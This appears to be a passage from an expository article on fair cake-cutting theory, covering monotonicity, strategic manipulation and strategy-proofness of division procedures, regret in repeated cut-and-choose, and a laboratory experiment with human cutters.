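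The rule's monotonicity also depends on being able to split the good. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) reports that maximising the product is not monotonic for indivisible objects with additive values, however the rule breaks ties. *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (2021) finds the same failure in a version of adjusted winner that keeps every object whole. The original adjusted winner, a procedure for two people, may split one object.

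In the simplest case, each agent either wants an object or does not. For two such agents, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) proves that a rule must maximise the product if it satisfies monotonicity and five other conditions, one of which is that nobody gains by lying.

### Three or more agents

For connected pieces, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai left open whether any rule for three or more agents is proportional, weakly Pareto-optimal and resource-monotonic. The obvious extension of the rightmost-mark rule fails. With two agents, the rule gives the same division as a knife that moves from the right, so we can try that knife with three:

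| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the small cake, B and C call first and take slices 3 and 2, so A gets slice 1, worth 4. On the large cake, the new slice is worth a third of A's total, so A calls as soon as the knife has crossed it and gets a piece worth only 2.

They also asked for a rule that would in addition be population-monotonic, meaning that when an agent leaves and the others divide the cake again, none of them loses. With two agents this condition is trivial, because the one who stays gets the whole cake. The rightmost-mark rule is not defined for three agents, whereas both equitable rules are population-monotonic for any number of agents.

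These questions still appear to be open. The paper was published in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2018. The later works that the bibliographic database IDEAS lists as citing it cover topics such as manipulation, families who share a piece, and revenues from sports broadcasts, and none of their titles indicates an answer.

Solidarity may be easier to achieve under a different notion of fairness. Thomson (2006), in *Children crying at birthday parties. Why?*, studies round cakes from which each child gets one slice. If preferences are not additive, such a cake may have no division that is both envy-free and efficient. But efficient rules can satisfy several solidarity requirements if fairness means egalitarian equivalence, which requires a reference slice that every child likes exactly as much as their own.

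## Honesty in a single division

A procedure can reward honesty in two senses. It can guarantee an honest agent at least half of the cake by their own measure, whatever the other agent does. It can also be strategy-proof, which usually means that no agent can ever gain by lying. Every one-cut procedure described so far guarantees an honest agent at least half, but none is strategy-proof.

In cut-and-choose, the cutter lies by cutting somewhere other than their half-point. In a moving-knife procedure, an agent lies by waiting until the knife has passed their half-point before calling. An agent who reports to a referee lies by giving a false mark or a false value measure.

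### A cutter who knows the chooser's half-point

Suppose A cuts the vanilla and chocolate cake and knows that B's half-point is 1/2. An honest cut at 3/8 gives A exactly half. If A cuts at 0.499 instead, B still prefers the right piece, which is worth 0.501 to B, and A keeps the left piece, which is worth 0.665 to A. As the cut approaches 1/2, A's value approaches 2/3, which is what A would get as the chooser if B cut honestly.

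*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit the cutter's Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The cutter gets this value by cutting at the chooser's half-point, if the chooser breaks the tie in the cutter's favour. On this cake it is 2/3 when A cuts and 5/8 when B cuts.

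No other cut gives A more. If A cuts to the left of 1/2, A gets only part of [0, 1/2]. If A cuts to the right of 1/2, B takes the left piece and A gets part of [1/2, 1], all of which is worth only 1/3 to A. So when both agents are hungry, the cutter gains exactly as much from knowing the chooser's half-point as from swapping roles.

The knowledge has to be accurate. If A cuts at 0.51 by mistake, B takes the left piece and A gets 0.327. Rough knowledge can still help. If A knows only that B's half-point is between 0.4 and 0.6, a cut at 0.4 is safe and gives A 0.533. If A thinks every point in that range is equally likely, a cut at 0.4375 gives A the highest average value, 0.552, with about an 81 per cent chance of getting 0.583 and otherwise 0.417.

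With one cut, A needs only one honest answer from B, to a cut query at 1/2. Brânzei and Phillips study the harder case in which the cutter makes k cuts and offers the chooser two shares. For any fixed k of two or more, the number of queries needed to get within ε of the Stackelberg value grows in proportion to 1/ε, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes about ten times as many queries. Many queries are needed because the best division may have to cut through one short stretch of the cake, which is hard to find.

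The chooser cannot gain by lying in a single division, because taking the piece they value less would leave them worse off. A chooser who will meet the same cutter again may have a reason to hide their preferences.

### Late calls and moved marks

With a knife moving from the left, B calls at 1/2, so A can let the knife pass 3/8 and call just before 1/2. If A waits too long, B calls first and A gets the right piece, which is worth only 1/3 to A.

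An agent can sometimes gain by delaying their call without hurting the other. *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2013) describes one agent who values the cake evenly and another who wants only the last quarter. If both are honest, the first agent calls at 1/2 and gets half. By waiting until 3/4, the first agent gets three quarters, and the other still gets everything they want. The first agent could also wait until just before 7/8, when the other would call, and leave them with barely more than half of what they want.

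An agent who reports a mark can gain in the same way. In Banach and Knaster's trimming method, the second agent, A, needs no advance knowledge to do this. If B marks off the piece up to 1/2, A can trim a sliver from it and take a piece worth nearly 2/3. A runs no risk, because nobody trims after A.

The table shows the best lie against an honest opponent on the vanilla and chocolate cake.

| Procedure | Liar | Lie | Honest value | Value approached by lying |
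|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, A cuts | A | Cut just left of 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Cut-and-choose, B cuts | B | Cut just right of 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Moving knife from the left | A | Call just before 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Trimming, B starts | A | Trim to just left of 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Leftmost mark | A | Mark just left of 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Rightmost mark | B | Mark just right of 3/8 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
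| Midpoint of the marks | A | Mark just left of 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Midpoint of the marks | B | Mark just right of 3/8 | 0.563 | 0.625 |

Lying cannot get an agent more than the Stackelberg value, because the honest agent is guaranteed half. If B is honest, A's piece cannot extend past B's half-point, whether A gets the left or the right piece. This limit applies to every one-cut procedure that guarantees an honest agent half.

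The guarantee does not apply when both agents lie. Under the midpoint rule, suppose A marks 0.499 and B marks 0.376, each expecting the other to be honest. B's mark is now the left one, so B gets the left piece and A the right. The cut falls at 0.4375, and the pieces are worth 0.417 to A and 0.438 to B. Both get less than half, and each would prefer the other's piece.

### When both agents know each other's values

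A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing their own strategy alone. If both agents know everything about each other, then in the equilibrium of cut-and-choose the cutter cuts at the chooser's half-point. The chooser values the two pieces equally and takes the one the cutter does not want. If the chooser did anything else, the cutter would have no best cut, because cutting slightly closer to the half-point would always be better.

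*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (2013) notes that this outcome is envy-free but that the cutter would rather be the chooser. That is true of cautious agents, but in the equilibrium the preference reverses. Nicolò and Yu designed a different two-agent procedure so that neither agent would envy the other's role.

For the moving knife, Brânzei and Miltersen assume that each agent fixes a threshold in advance and calls when the left piece reaches that value. If both call together, a tie-breaking rule decides who gets the piece. With two hungry agents, the strategies form an equilibrium exactly when both call at the same point, the division is envy-free, and the other agent takes all the rest.

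Suppose that A wins ties on the vanilla and chocolate cake, and that both agents plan to call at 0.45. A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.55. A would get a smaller piece by calling earlier, and only 0.4 by waiting, because B would take the left piece. B would get less than 0.45 by calling earlier, and still 0.55 by waiting. The same reasoning works for every point from 3/8 to 1/2, so every fair cut is an equilibrium outcome.

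If B wins ties instead, there is no equilibrium, because B would get the left piece and no cut gives both agents at least half in that order. The designer would therefore have to know whose half-point is further left to choose a tie-breaking rule that gives an equilibrium. Brânzei and Miltersen show that approximate equilibria exist under any tie-breaking rule. For instance, if A plans to call just before 0.45 and B at 0.45, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing plans.

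B's plan to call at 0.45 works as a threat because thresholds are fixed in advance. Calling at 0.45 would give B only 0.45, and B would get more by letting the knife move on if A then calls before 0.55. If B can reconsider while the knife is moving, A has good reason to ignore the threat and wait until almost 1/2.

### The dispute over the surplus procedure

Brams and colleagues claimed in 2006 that their surplus procedure is strategy-proof and that any procedure that makes the equitable cut is not. Their definition of strategy-proof is much weaker than the usual one. They called a procedure strategy-vulnerable if an agent can lie and "assuredly do better, whatever the value function of the other player", and strategy-proof otherwise. They assumed cautious agents, who lie only if they are sure to gain.

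Hill proved that every fair procedure is strategy-proof under this definition. In Hill's proof, two agents with the same values tell the same lie, so one of them must get at most half. In a shorter argument, only A lies. Whatever A reports, B's true values may be the same as A's, and B may report them honestly. A fair procedure then gives B at least half by those values, so A gets at most half, which A could have guaranteed by being honest. The claim about the surplus procedure is therefore true but trivial, and the claim about the equitable cut is false.

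Hill and Morrison also reject the idea that a procedure deserves credit because liars may get less than their fair share. Liars run that risk under essentially every procedure. For example, if both agents falsely report that they value the cake evenly, and each really wants only the part the other receives, both get nothing they value.

Brams and colleagues accepted the error and replaced "assuredly do better" with "do at least as well and sometimes better". Under the amended definition, a procedure is strategy-proof if every lie that can help can also hurt. The equitable cut is not strategy-proof in this sense, because A can report the true half-point but claim to value the cake near it at almost nothing, so that the referee has to give A more cake to make the two values look equal.

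Hill and Morrison, adapting an example by K. Teh, found a lie that defeats the 2006 surplus procedure as well. If the stretch between A's half-point and some other point is worth s to A, A reports that it is worth 2s². A's half-point and total value stay the same, because 2s² is 1/2 when s is 1/2. But A's reported fraction of the surplus is the square of the true fraction, and so smaller. To equalise the fractions, the referee moves the cut towards B's half-point. A gains whenever the two half-points differ and loses nothing when they coincide.

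On the vanilla and chocolate cake, let y be the fraction of the surplus that A gets, so B gets 1 − y. A's report makes A's fraction look like y². The referee therefore solves y² = 1 − y, which gives y ≈ 0.618. The cut moves from 0.4375 to about 0.452, and A's value rises from 0.583 to 0.603.

Rule 5b, which Brams and colleagues added in 2007, reverses this result. Both fractions now appear to be 0.382, which is below one half, so the rule applies. A's reported surplus is worth only 1/18 and B's is worth 1/8, so B wins and gets 9/13 of the surplus. The cut moves to about 0.413, and A gets 0.551.

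| Rules | Honest cut | A's value | Cut after the lie | A's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus procedure, 2006 | 0.438 | 0.583 | 0.452 | 0.603 |
| Surplus procedure, 2007 | 0.438 | 0.583 | 0.413 | 0.551 |
| Equitable cut | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.469 | 0.625 |

The failure of one lie does not prove that honesty is always best. The 2007 rules do pass the amended test for hungry agents, because every lie by A can hurt A against some honest B:

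- If A reports a false half-point, B's half-point may lie between the true one and the false one, which leaves A with less than half.
- If A undervalues the stretch from A's half-point to some point b, B's half-point may be at b. B may also value this stretch more than A does, with most of that value close to A's half-point. B is then the winner, and A's understatement increases B's fraction.
- If A only overvalues such stretches, B's half-point may lie where A's report is accurate or nearly so, with the honest cut just before it, where A's report is too high. A then appears to have too large a fraction, and the referee moves the cut back.

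Brams and colleagues argued similarly in 2007, but they still stated the original definition, which makes their theorem trivial. A procedure can pass the amended test without being strategy-proof in the usual sense. If A knows that B's half-point is 1/2, A can report a half-point of 0.499 and get at least 0.665 under either version.

Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, call the same idea risk-averse truthfulness. They also define a stronger version, in which every lie that could benefit the liar must also risk leaving them with less than a fair share. Cut-and-choose meets the stronger definition, because any dishonest cut carries that risk. The moving knife doesn't meet it in general, but does with two hungry agents, since an agent who calls late may get a right piece worth less than half. The 2007 surplus procedure doesn't meet it, because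 an agent who reports a true half-point is sure of half and can still gain by lying about the rest.

### Why no fair one-cut rule is strategy-proof

A better rule for placing the cut would not solve the problem. Suppose a rule makes one cut based on the value measures that two hungry agents report, and always gives each agent at least half of the cake's value according to that agent's report. Suppose also that the agents' half-points differ, with h_A to the left of h_B, and that the rule cuts at x when both agents are honest.

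- If x is to the left of h_B, A can report a half-point between x and h_B. The rule must now cut at that point or further right, so A's piece grows.
- If x is at h_B, B can report a half-point between h_A and h_B. The rule must now cut at that point or further left, so B's piece grows.

At least one agent can gain by lying whenever the half-points differ. Menon and Larson (2017) prove in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* that if each agent must get a connected piece, no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee even a fixed fraction of a fair share.

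Allowing several pieces does not help procedures that ask cut and evaluation queries. In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen (2015) prove that any strategy-proof discrete procedure of this kind for two hungry agents is a dictatorship if it does not use chance. One fixed agent gets the whole cake, and nobody can gain by lying because no answer changes the result. With three or more hungry agents, someone always gets nothing under such a procedure.

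A referee who collects complete value measures gives the agents fewer chances to manipulate, because they cannot react to each other's answers. Whether a strategy-proof and proportional rule exists in this setting was an open question for about a decade. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule is both, even for two hungry agents whose densities are constant on each of a few intervals, and even if the rule may discard some of the cake.

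The proof assumes that such a rule exists and examines it in six cases. The cake has four parts of equal length, and ε is a tiny positive number.

| Case | A's density on the four parts | B's density on the four parts | A must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Parts 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | Parts 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | Parts 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | Parts 1 and 3 |
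| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | Parts 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | Impossible |

In case 1, each agent must get half the length, and we can call A's half parts 1 and 2. In case 2, B could pretend to value everything evenly, and in case 5, B could repeat the report from case 2, so B must get parts 3 and 4 in both cases.

In case 3, A cannot get more than half the length, because otherwise A would make the same report in case 2. The rule must also be fair to both agents, so it must give each agent half of parts 1 and 2 and half of parts 3 and 4. We can label the parts so that A gets 1 and 3. In case 4, A could repeat the report from case 3, so A must get parts 1 and 3 again.

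In case 6, A could pretend to value everything evenly and get all of part 1, as in case 5, so an honest A must get nearly all of it. B's fair share is 3/8. B can get only about 1/4 from parts 3 and 4, because otherwise B would use its case 6 report in case 4. B therefore needs about half of part 1, but nearly all of that part must go to A.

No deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee each of two agents even 97.4 per cent of a fair share, or about 0.487 of the cake. Bu and colleagues leave open whether such a rule can guarantee a smaller share.

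The difficulty is that a cake has no fixed parts. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) observes that when agents divide several uniform goods, splitting each good evenly is both fair and strategy-proof. With a cake, the agents' reports determine where one uniform stretch ends and the next begins, so a lie can change what the referee splits.

Strategy-proofness becomes possible if the agents' tastes are restricted. Bu and colleagues give a rule for densities that all rise, or all fall, from left to right. For two falling densities, the referee splits the cake wherever A's reported density jumps, gives A the right-hand half of each stretch, and gives B the rest. On the vanilla and chocolate cake, A gets [1/4, 1/2] and [3/4, 1], which are worth 1/2 to A. If A reported other jumps, A would get the right-hand halves of other stretches, each worth at most half of its stretch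 to A because A's density falls. B's report has no effect. The rule never gives A more than half. In this example, each agent gets two separate pieces.

Randomness can also remove the incentive to lie. In Austin's procedure, a random draw decides who gets which of two shares that make up the whole cake. Each agent gets half on average whatever the shares are, so nobody can raise their average by lying, and an honest agent gets exactly half for certain. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) confirms that random rules can be truthful on average and envy-free every time, while truthful rules without randomness cannot even be proportional. Bu and colleagues object that agents may care about risk as well as averages, and that a trustworthy source of randomness can be hard to find.

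When the objects are indivisible, cut-and-choose guarantees each of two agents their Maxmin, the value of the worse bundle when that agent splits the objects as evenly as possible. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (2026) proves that a randomized rule can guarantee at most two thirds of the Maxmin if no agent can raise their average value by lying. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) describes a rule that achieves two thirds.

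### Obvious and less obvious lies

Since no fair one-cut rule can rule out every profitable lie, Ortega and Segal-Halevi ask which rules avoid lies that are easy to spot. Adapting a definition by Troyan and Morrill, they call a profitable lie obvious if its best possible result is better than the best result of honesty, or its worst possible result is better than the worst. An agent can compare these results without knowing anything about the other agent. A rule is not obviously manipulable if it allows no obvious lie.

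An honest A gets exactly half in the worst case under every procedure in the table, so the comparison usually depends on the best cases. The values are for A on the vanilla and chocolate cake.

| Procedure | Best case if honest | Best case if lying | Obvious lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, A cuts | 0.50 | nearly 1 | yes |
| Moving knife, when it reaches 3/8 | 0.50 | nearly 1 | yes |
| Trimming, after B marks 1/2 | 0.50 | nearly 0.67 | yes |
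| Midpoint of the marks | 0.79 | nearly 1 | yes |
| Leftmost mark | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | no |
| Rightmost mark | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | no |

The moving knife and the leftmost-mark rule give honest agents the same division, but only the knife lets an agent improve its best case by lying. When the knife reaches 3/8, A knows that B has not called yet. Calling honestly gives A exactly half, while waiting might give A almost the whole cake. Under the leftmost-mark rule, A reports without knowing anything about B's mark. B might mark a point close to the left end, which would give an honest A nearly everything, so no lie has a better best case. With trimming, lying also improves A's worst case, because A already knows B's mark.

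Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that maximising the product of the agents' values also passes, although it may give an agent several pieces. Any rule that collects complete value measures and is always proportional passes the worst-case half of the test. If A lies, an honest B may have the same values that A truly has, and since B gets at least half by those values, A gets at most half.

By the same reasoning, the equitable cut and both versions of the surplus procedure pass the whole test for hungry agents. An honest A gets half at worst and nearly the whole cake at best, when B sees almost no value except at the far end. Yet Hill and Morrison's lie beats honesty without any risk under the equitable cut and the 2006 surplus procedure. A lie can therefore be safe and profitable without being obvious in this sense, because the test compares only the best and worst cases and the lie improves the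 results in between.

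## Repeated cut-and-choose and behaviour in experiments

In a single division, a cutter who wants to exploit the chooser must already know the chooser's half-point. If the same two agents repeatedly divide the same kind of cake, the cutter can learn the half-point from the chooser's choices.

Brânzei and colleagues study this game. In each of T rounds, A cuts a new, identical cake once, B takes one of the pieces, and A gets the other. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had analysed a small version in their 1995 book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Their cake has a cherry, which the cutter doesn't care about and the chooser may or may not like. The cutter knows only the probability that the chooser likes it, and may cut at only two places. The two agents act at the same time, so the chooser picks a side without seeing the cut.

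Brânzei and colleagues allow any cut and any two value measures whose densities stay between two positive constants, so both agents are hungry. They analyse the simultaneous version and the sequential one, which is ordinary cut-and-choose played T times, with B seeing each cut before choosing.

### Searching for the chooser's half-point

Suppose that B is myopic, meaning that B takes the piece they prefer in every round. A first cuts at A's own half-point. B's choice shows on which side of the cut B's half-point lies. A then cuts the remaining range into two parts that A values equally, and repeats this step. On the cake of vanilla and chocolate, where B's half-point is 1/2, the search goes like this:

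| Round | Cut | B takes | A's value | Range left for B's half-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | right | 0.500 | 0.375 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | left | 0.250 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.469 | right | 0.625 | 0.469 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.531 | left | 0.313 | 0.469 to 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.492 | right | 0.656 | 0.492 to 0.531 |
| 6 | 0.508 | left | 0.328 | 0.492 to 0.508 |

During the search, A averages 0.445 over these six rounds, less than the 0.5 that honest cuts would have given. From the seventh round on, A cuts at 0.492, B takes the right piece, and A gets 0.656 each round. By the ninth round A's total is ahead of an honest cutter's, and after 100 rounds A's average is 0.644. B would have got 0.625 per round against an honest cutter, but now gets 0.508.

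A's regret is the sum, over all rounds, of A's Stackelberg value (here 2/3) minus what A gets. Each round of searching adds at most 1 to the regret and halves A's value for the remaining range. After about log₂ T rounds the range is worth roughly 1/T to A, so the later rounds together add only a constant. The regret therefore grows no faster than log T. In a game of a million rounds, the search takes about 20 rounds. The written proof stops the search after ln T rounds, which is slightly too early because the later rounds could then add regret that grows like T^0.31. Searching for log₂ T rounds fixes this.

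### A chooser who sometimes takes the worse piece

B can resist by occasionally taking the piece they like less. When the cut is close to B's half-point, B loses little by doing this, but A loses a lot. If A cuts the vanilla and chocolate cake at 0.49 and B takes the left piece, B gives up 0.02, but A gets 0.347 instead of 0.653.

Brânzei and colleagues measure B's resistance by B's regret, the total value B gives up by not taking the preferred piece every time. They assume that this regret grows no faster than T^α for some 0 ≤ α < 1. If α = 0, the total stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

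If A knows α, A can still approach the Stackelberg value. A divides the current range into six parts of equal value and cuts many times at each of the five points between them, noting which piece B takes more often. B can produce a false majority without too much regret only at a cut very close to B's half-point. A therefore finds the part where B's majority choice switches from the right piece to the left, and keeps that part and its two neighbours. This halves the range and keeps B's half-point inside it, even if one of the five majorities is false. With about T^((1+α)/2) repetitions of each cut, A's regret is at most of order T^((1+α)/2) log T. For α = 0 this is √T log T, so A's average shortfall per round tends to zero as T grows.

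Apart from the logarithm, A cannot do better. B can act as if its half-point were closer to A's by about T^((α−1)/2), and keep this up for about T^((1+α)/2) rounds. B loses at most about that distance with each false choice, for a total of about T^α, which is within the loss allowed to B. A loses a fixed amount each time. B can then go back to choosing honestly, and A's loss remains.

A cutter who doesn't know α is much worse off. The best regret A can guarantee is of order T/log T, which, ignoring constants, still averages about 0.07 per round over a million rounds. If A tries for a regret of order T^β with β below 1, some B whose own regret also grows like T^β can leave A with a regret proportional to T. This B imitates a more myopic chooser with a different half-point, and A cannot tell the two apart.

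These results hold only if B sees the cut before choosing. In the simultaneous version, if A can predict that B will take the right-hand piece, A can cut at the right-hand end and keep the whole cake. B must therefore choose at random, and A can't rely on getting the Stackelberg value.

### Holding both averages near one half

B can also stop A from gaining an advantage in the long run. In the simultaneous version, B can do this by tossing a coin in every round to choose a piece, which gives both agents 1/2 on average wherever A cuts.

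In the sequential version, B can replace the coin with a deterministic rule. B divides the cake into about √T intervals that B values equally, and alternates between the left and right pieces separately within each interval. Two successive cuts in the same interval are nearly the same, and B takes the left piece once and the right piece once. Each agent therefore gets a total of about 1 over the two rounds, and A can gain at most about the value of one small interval. Alternating without the intervals would fail, because A could cut at 0 whenever B was due to take the left piece and at 1 whenever B was due to take the right one.

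B is guaranteed an average of at least 1/2 − 1/√T over T rounds. On the vanilla and chocolate cake, A's average is at most 1/2 + 3/√T. After 10,000 rounds, B therefore averages at least 0.49 and A at most 0.53. Against a myopic chooser, A can average almost 0.667.

A has a strategy of the same kind, which holds B's average down to about 1/2. It uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about games in which a player keeps several scores at once. The theorem gives conditions under which the player can force the averages of all the scores into a chosen region. Here A lists imagined choosers with different value measures and scores each one by what the pieces B has taken would have been worth to that chooser. A wants every average to be at most 1/2.

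An example with two imagined choosers, V and C, illustrates the steps. V values the vanilla at 0.9 and the chocolate at 0.1, and C has the opposite tastes.

1. A cuts at 0.5, and B takes the left piece. It is worth 0.9 to V and 0.1 to C.
2. Only V is above 1/2, so A cuts at V's half-point, 0.278. Both pieces are worth 0.5 to V, whose average falls to 0.7 whatever B does. If B takes the right piece, it is worth 0.944 to C, whose average rises to 0.522.
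3. Both averages are now above 1/2, V's by much more. A mixes the two value measures, weighting each by its excess, and cuts at the half-point of the mixture, about 0.305.

Whichever piece B takes after such a cut, its value to the weighted mixture is exactly 1/2, and this pulls the excesses towards zero.

B could have any of infinitely many value measures, so A's list must be infinite and contain a close approximation to each of them. A also adds A's own measure to the list. If the pieces B takes are worth at most 1/2 on average by A's measure, the pieces left for A are worth at least 1/2 on average.

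A has a strong guarantee of at least 1/2 − 4/√(T−1) on average. The upper limit on B's average is very weak, because it exceeds 1/2 by a term that shrinks only like 1/ln T. With the theorem's constants, on a cake whose densities are at most 4/3, this limit doesn't fall below 1 until after about five quadrillion rounds. It is a worst-case bound, and B's average may come down much sooner.

On the vanilla and chocolate cake, both agents would average more than 1/2 if they followed the midpoint rule honestly in every round, or took turns to cut honestly. Brânzei and colleagues compare the strategies with spiteful bidding in auctions, where a buyer is less happy if the others are too satisfied. B gains almost nothing by keeping A's payoff down, since a myopic B also ends up with about 1/2 against a searching A. But B also loses little, so B could credibly threaten to use the strategy unless A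 agrees to a cut that shares the surplus.

Agents' average payoffs can also approach 1/2 without either agent aiming for it. In fictitious play, each agent picks the best response to how often the other has made each choice so far. Brânzei and colleagues prove that in the simultaneous version, both agents' average payoffs then converge to 1/2. After 10,000 rounds, A's average is within about 0.063 of 1/2 and B's within 0.032.

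In most individual rounds, one agent gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing. If B has taken the right piece more often than the left, A's best response is to cut at the right-hand end, hoping that B will take the empty right piece. B eventually responds by taking the left piece, A later moves the cut to the left-hand end, and the cycle repeats, more slowly each time. A cuts inside the cake only when B's past choices are exactly balanced, which happens less and less often.

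### More than one cut

With one cut, A can easily learn how B will choose, because A needs to know only B's half-point and each choice B makes predicts B's choice for every cut on one side of that cut.

Extra cuts can make A's knowledge of B's values more useful if A can use several pieces. On the six-slice cake that A values evenly and B values at 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1, both agents' half-points are at 3, so A's Stackelberg value with one cut is 1/2. With two cuts, A can offer B a piece of length 1.5 from the two middle slices, which is worth half the cake to B, and keep the rest, which is worth three quarters of the cake to A.

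Brânzei and Phillips show that the better payoff is also harder to learn. For each left cut, at most one right cut makes the middle piece worth exactly half the cake to B. A can find that right cut by binary search, but has to repeat the search for many left cuts to find the best pair. If A tries left cuts at a spacing of ε, the searches take about (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds, and the best pair found falls short by about ε in every later round. The two losses balance when ε is about √(log T / T), which gives a total regret of about √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

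No strategy for A has a worst-case regret much smaller than √T, because the best division may depend on one short stretch of cake that is hard to find. Suppose the stretch is about 1/√T wide. If A never finds it, A loses about 1/√T in each of T rounds. To find it, A may have to try about √T places, losing a fixed amount on each wrong guess. The regret is about √T either way.

With arbitrary pieces, even a myopic B can have a value measure that gives A a regret of at least order T/(log T)², which is almost proportional to T. This is because B's cake can contain an endless series of ever shorter stretches, each with its more valuable half on either the left or the right. A must learn which half is more valuable in every stretch, but gets only one yes-or-no answer per round. Whether the regret can be fully proportional to T is an open question.

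The table gives the order of A's regret, leaving out constants and, except in the first entry and the last row, logarithms.

| What A may do | B is myopic | B gives up at most about T^α, and A knows α |
|---|---|---|
| One cut | log T | T^((1+α)/2) |
| Two cuts | √T | T^((2+α)/3) |
| Three or more cuts, a fixed number | √T | Between T^((2+α)/3) and T^((3+α)/4) |
| Arbitrary pieces | At least T/(log T)² | At least T/(log T)² |

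For two or more cuts, as for one, the best guarantee for a cutter who doesn't know α is of order T/log T.

Rules that require extra cuts can also protect the chooser. *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) considers a myopic chooser who faces a different cutter each day, when each cutter can see the earlier choices. The chooser can be exploited as early as the second day. If the chooser took the left half on the first day, a second cutter who prefers the right half can cut in the same place and be sure of getting it.

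The simplest remedy makes all the cuts from earlier days compulsory. The cutter must divide every resulting segment in two, and the chooser picks one of two groups of slices. At least one slice always lies in every group the chooser has taken so far, and all the chooser's value might be in it. The next cutter has to split this slice between the two groups and so can't predict the choice. This takes 1,023 cuts on the tenth day. Tamuz and colleagues also give a method that adapts to earlier choices and needs only three cuts a day. Both methods leave agents with scattered slices, so neither helps those who can use only one interval.

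### People as cutters

Kyropoulou and colleagues tested how people behave in these situations in a laboratory at the University of Essex in July 2018. They knew of no earlier experiment that used a cake rather than money or indivisible objects. Of the 136 participants, mostly undergraduates, 133 produced usable data on their cuts. Each participant played several procedures on a screen, including two for two agents. One was cut-and-choose, in which the participant always cut, and the other was the rule that cuts halfway between two marks.

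The opponent was a computer program that always played honestly, although the participants did not know this. The cake was 600 pixels long, and each side wanted 120 of them, worth one point each. The instructions explained that cutting the cake into two pieces worth 60 points each guaranteed at least 60 points, and that other cuts might give more or less. Participants divided the same cake seven times against the same opponent and saw the opponent's values only in the last two rounds. They earned a pound for every ten points they scored in two randomly chosen rounds.

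The researchers chose value measures that let participants gain many points by lying. In cut-and-choose, everything the participant wanted lay to the left of pixel 430, and the computer's half-point was at pixel 480. Any cut between these two pixels gave the participant all 120 points. Under the midpoint rule, the participant's half-point was at 300 and the computer's was at 220. An honest mark gave the participant 90 points, a mark between 220 and 240 gave all 120, and a mark to the left of 220 gave none.

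| | Cut-and-choose | Midpoint of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Points for honest play | 60 | 90 |
| Highest possible points | 120 | 120 |
| Average points, round 1 | 68 | 81 |
| Average points, round 5 | 82 | 91 |
| Average points, round 7 | 89 | 91 |
| Rounds with envy, opponent's values hidden | 8% | 19% |
| Rounds with envy, opponent's values shown | 4% | 16% |

Many participants were not honest even at the start. Kyropoulou and colleagues count a round as honest if the participant's points were within five of the honest result. In the first round, 69 per cent of participants were honest under the midpoint rule, but no more than half were honest under cut-and-choose. Once participants could see the opponent's values, no more than half were honest under either procedure.

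The participants improved with repetition, their average rising by 14 points over the first five rounds and by another 7 once they could see the opponent's values. But they used their information badly. If the computer took the right piece after one cut, cutting further left can only give the cutter a smaller piece. About 39 per cent of the cuts from the second round on were mistakes of this kind or the mirror image, and only 32 of the 133 participants never made one. Binary search would have earned about 97 points per round over the first five rounds, while the participants averaged 77. In the last round, even with the opponent's values visible, they earned about 30 points less than they could have.

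Under the midpoint rule, players who lied did little better than honest players. Kyropoulou and colleagues attribute this to a habit carried over from cut-and-choose, which everyone played first. Moving the cut a little to the right had helped them there, but under the midpoint rule they had to move their mark to the left to gain.

An honest participant could not have envied the computer, so all the envy came from participants' own cuts. Some of these cuts were failed experiments and others were careless. Envy was still rare in cut-and-choose, and it became rarer as people learned where the opponent's half-point was.

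The computer never hid its preferences, so the experiment tests how well people search for a half-point, but not how they behave as choosers who know that a cutter is watching. It also cannot show whether people resent having to cut. In a questionnaire, 82 per cent of 131 participants called cut-and-choose fair or very fair, and 88 per cent said the same of the midpoint rule. When they could name the fairest of all the procedures, 53 participants named cut-and-choose and 37 the midpoint rule. The participants were cutters with easily exploited opponents, and choosers might have answered differently.
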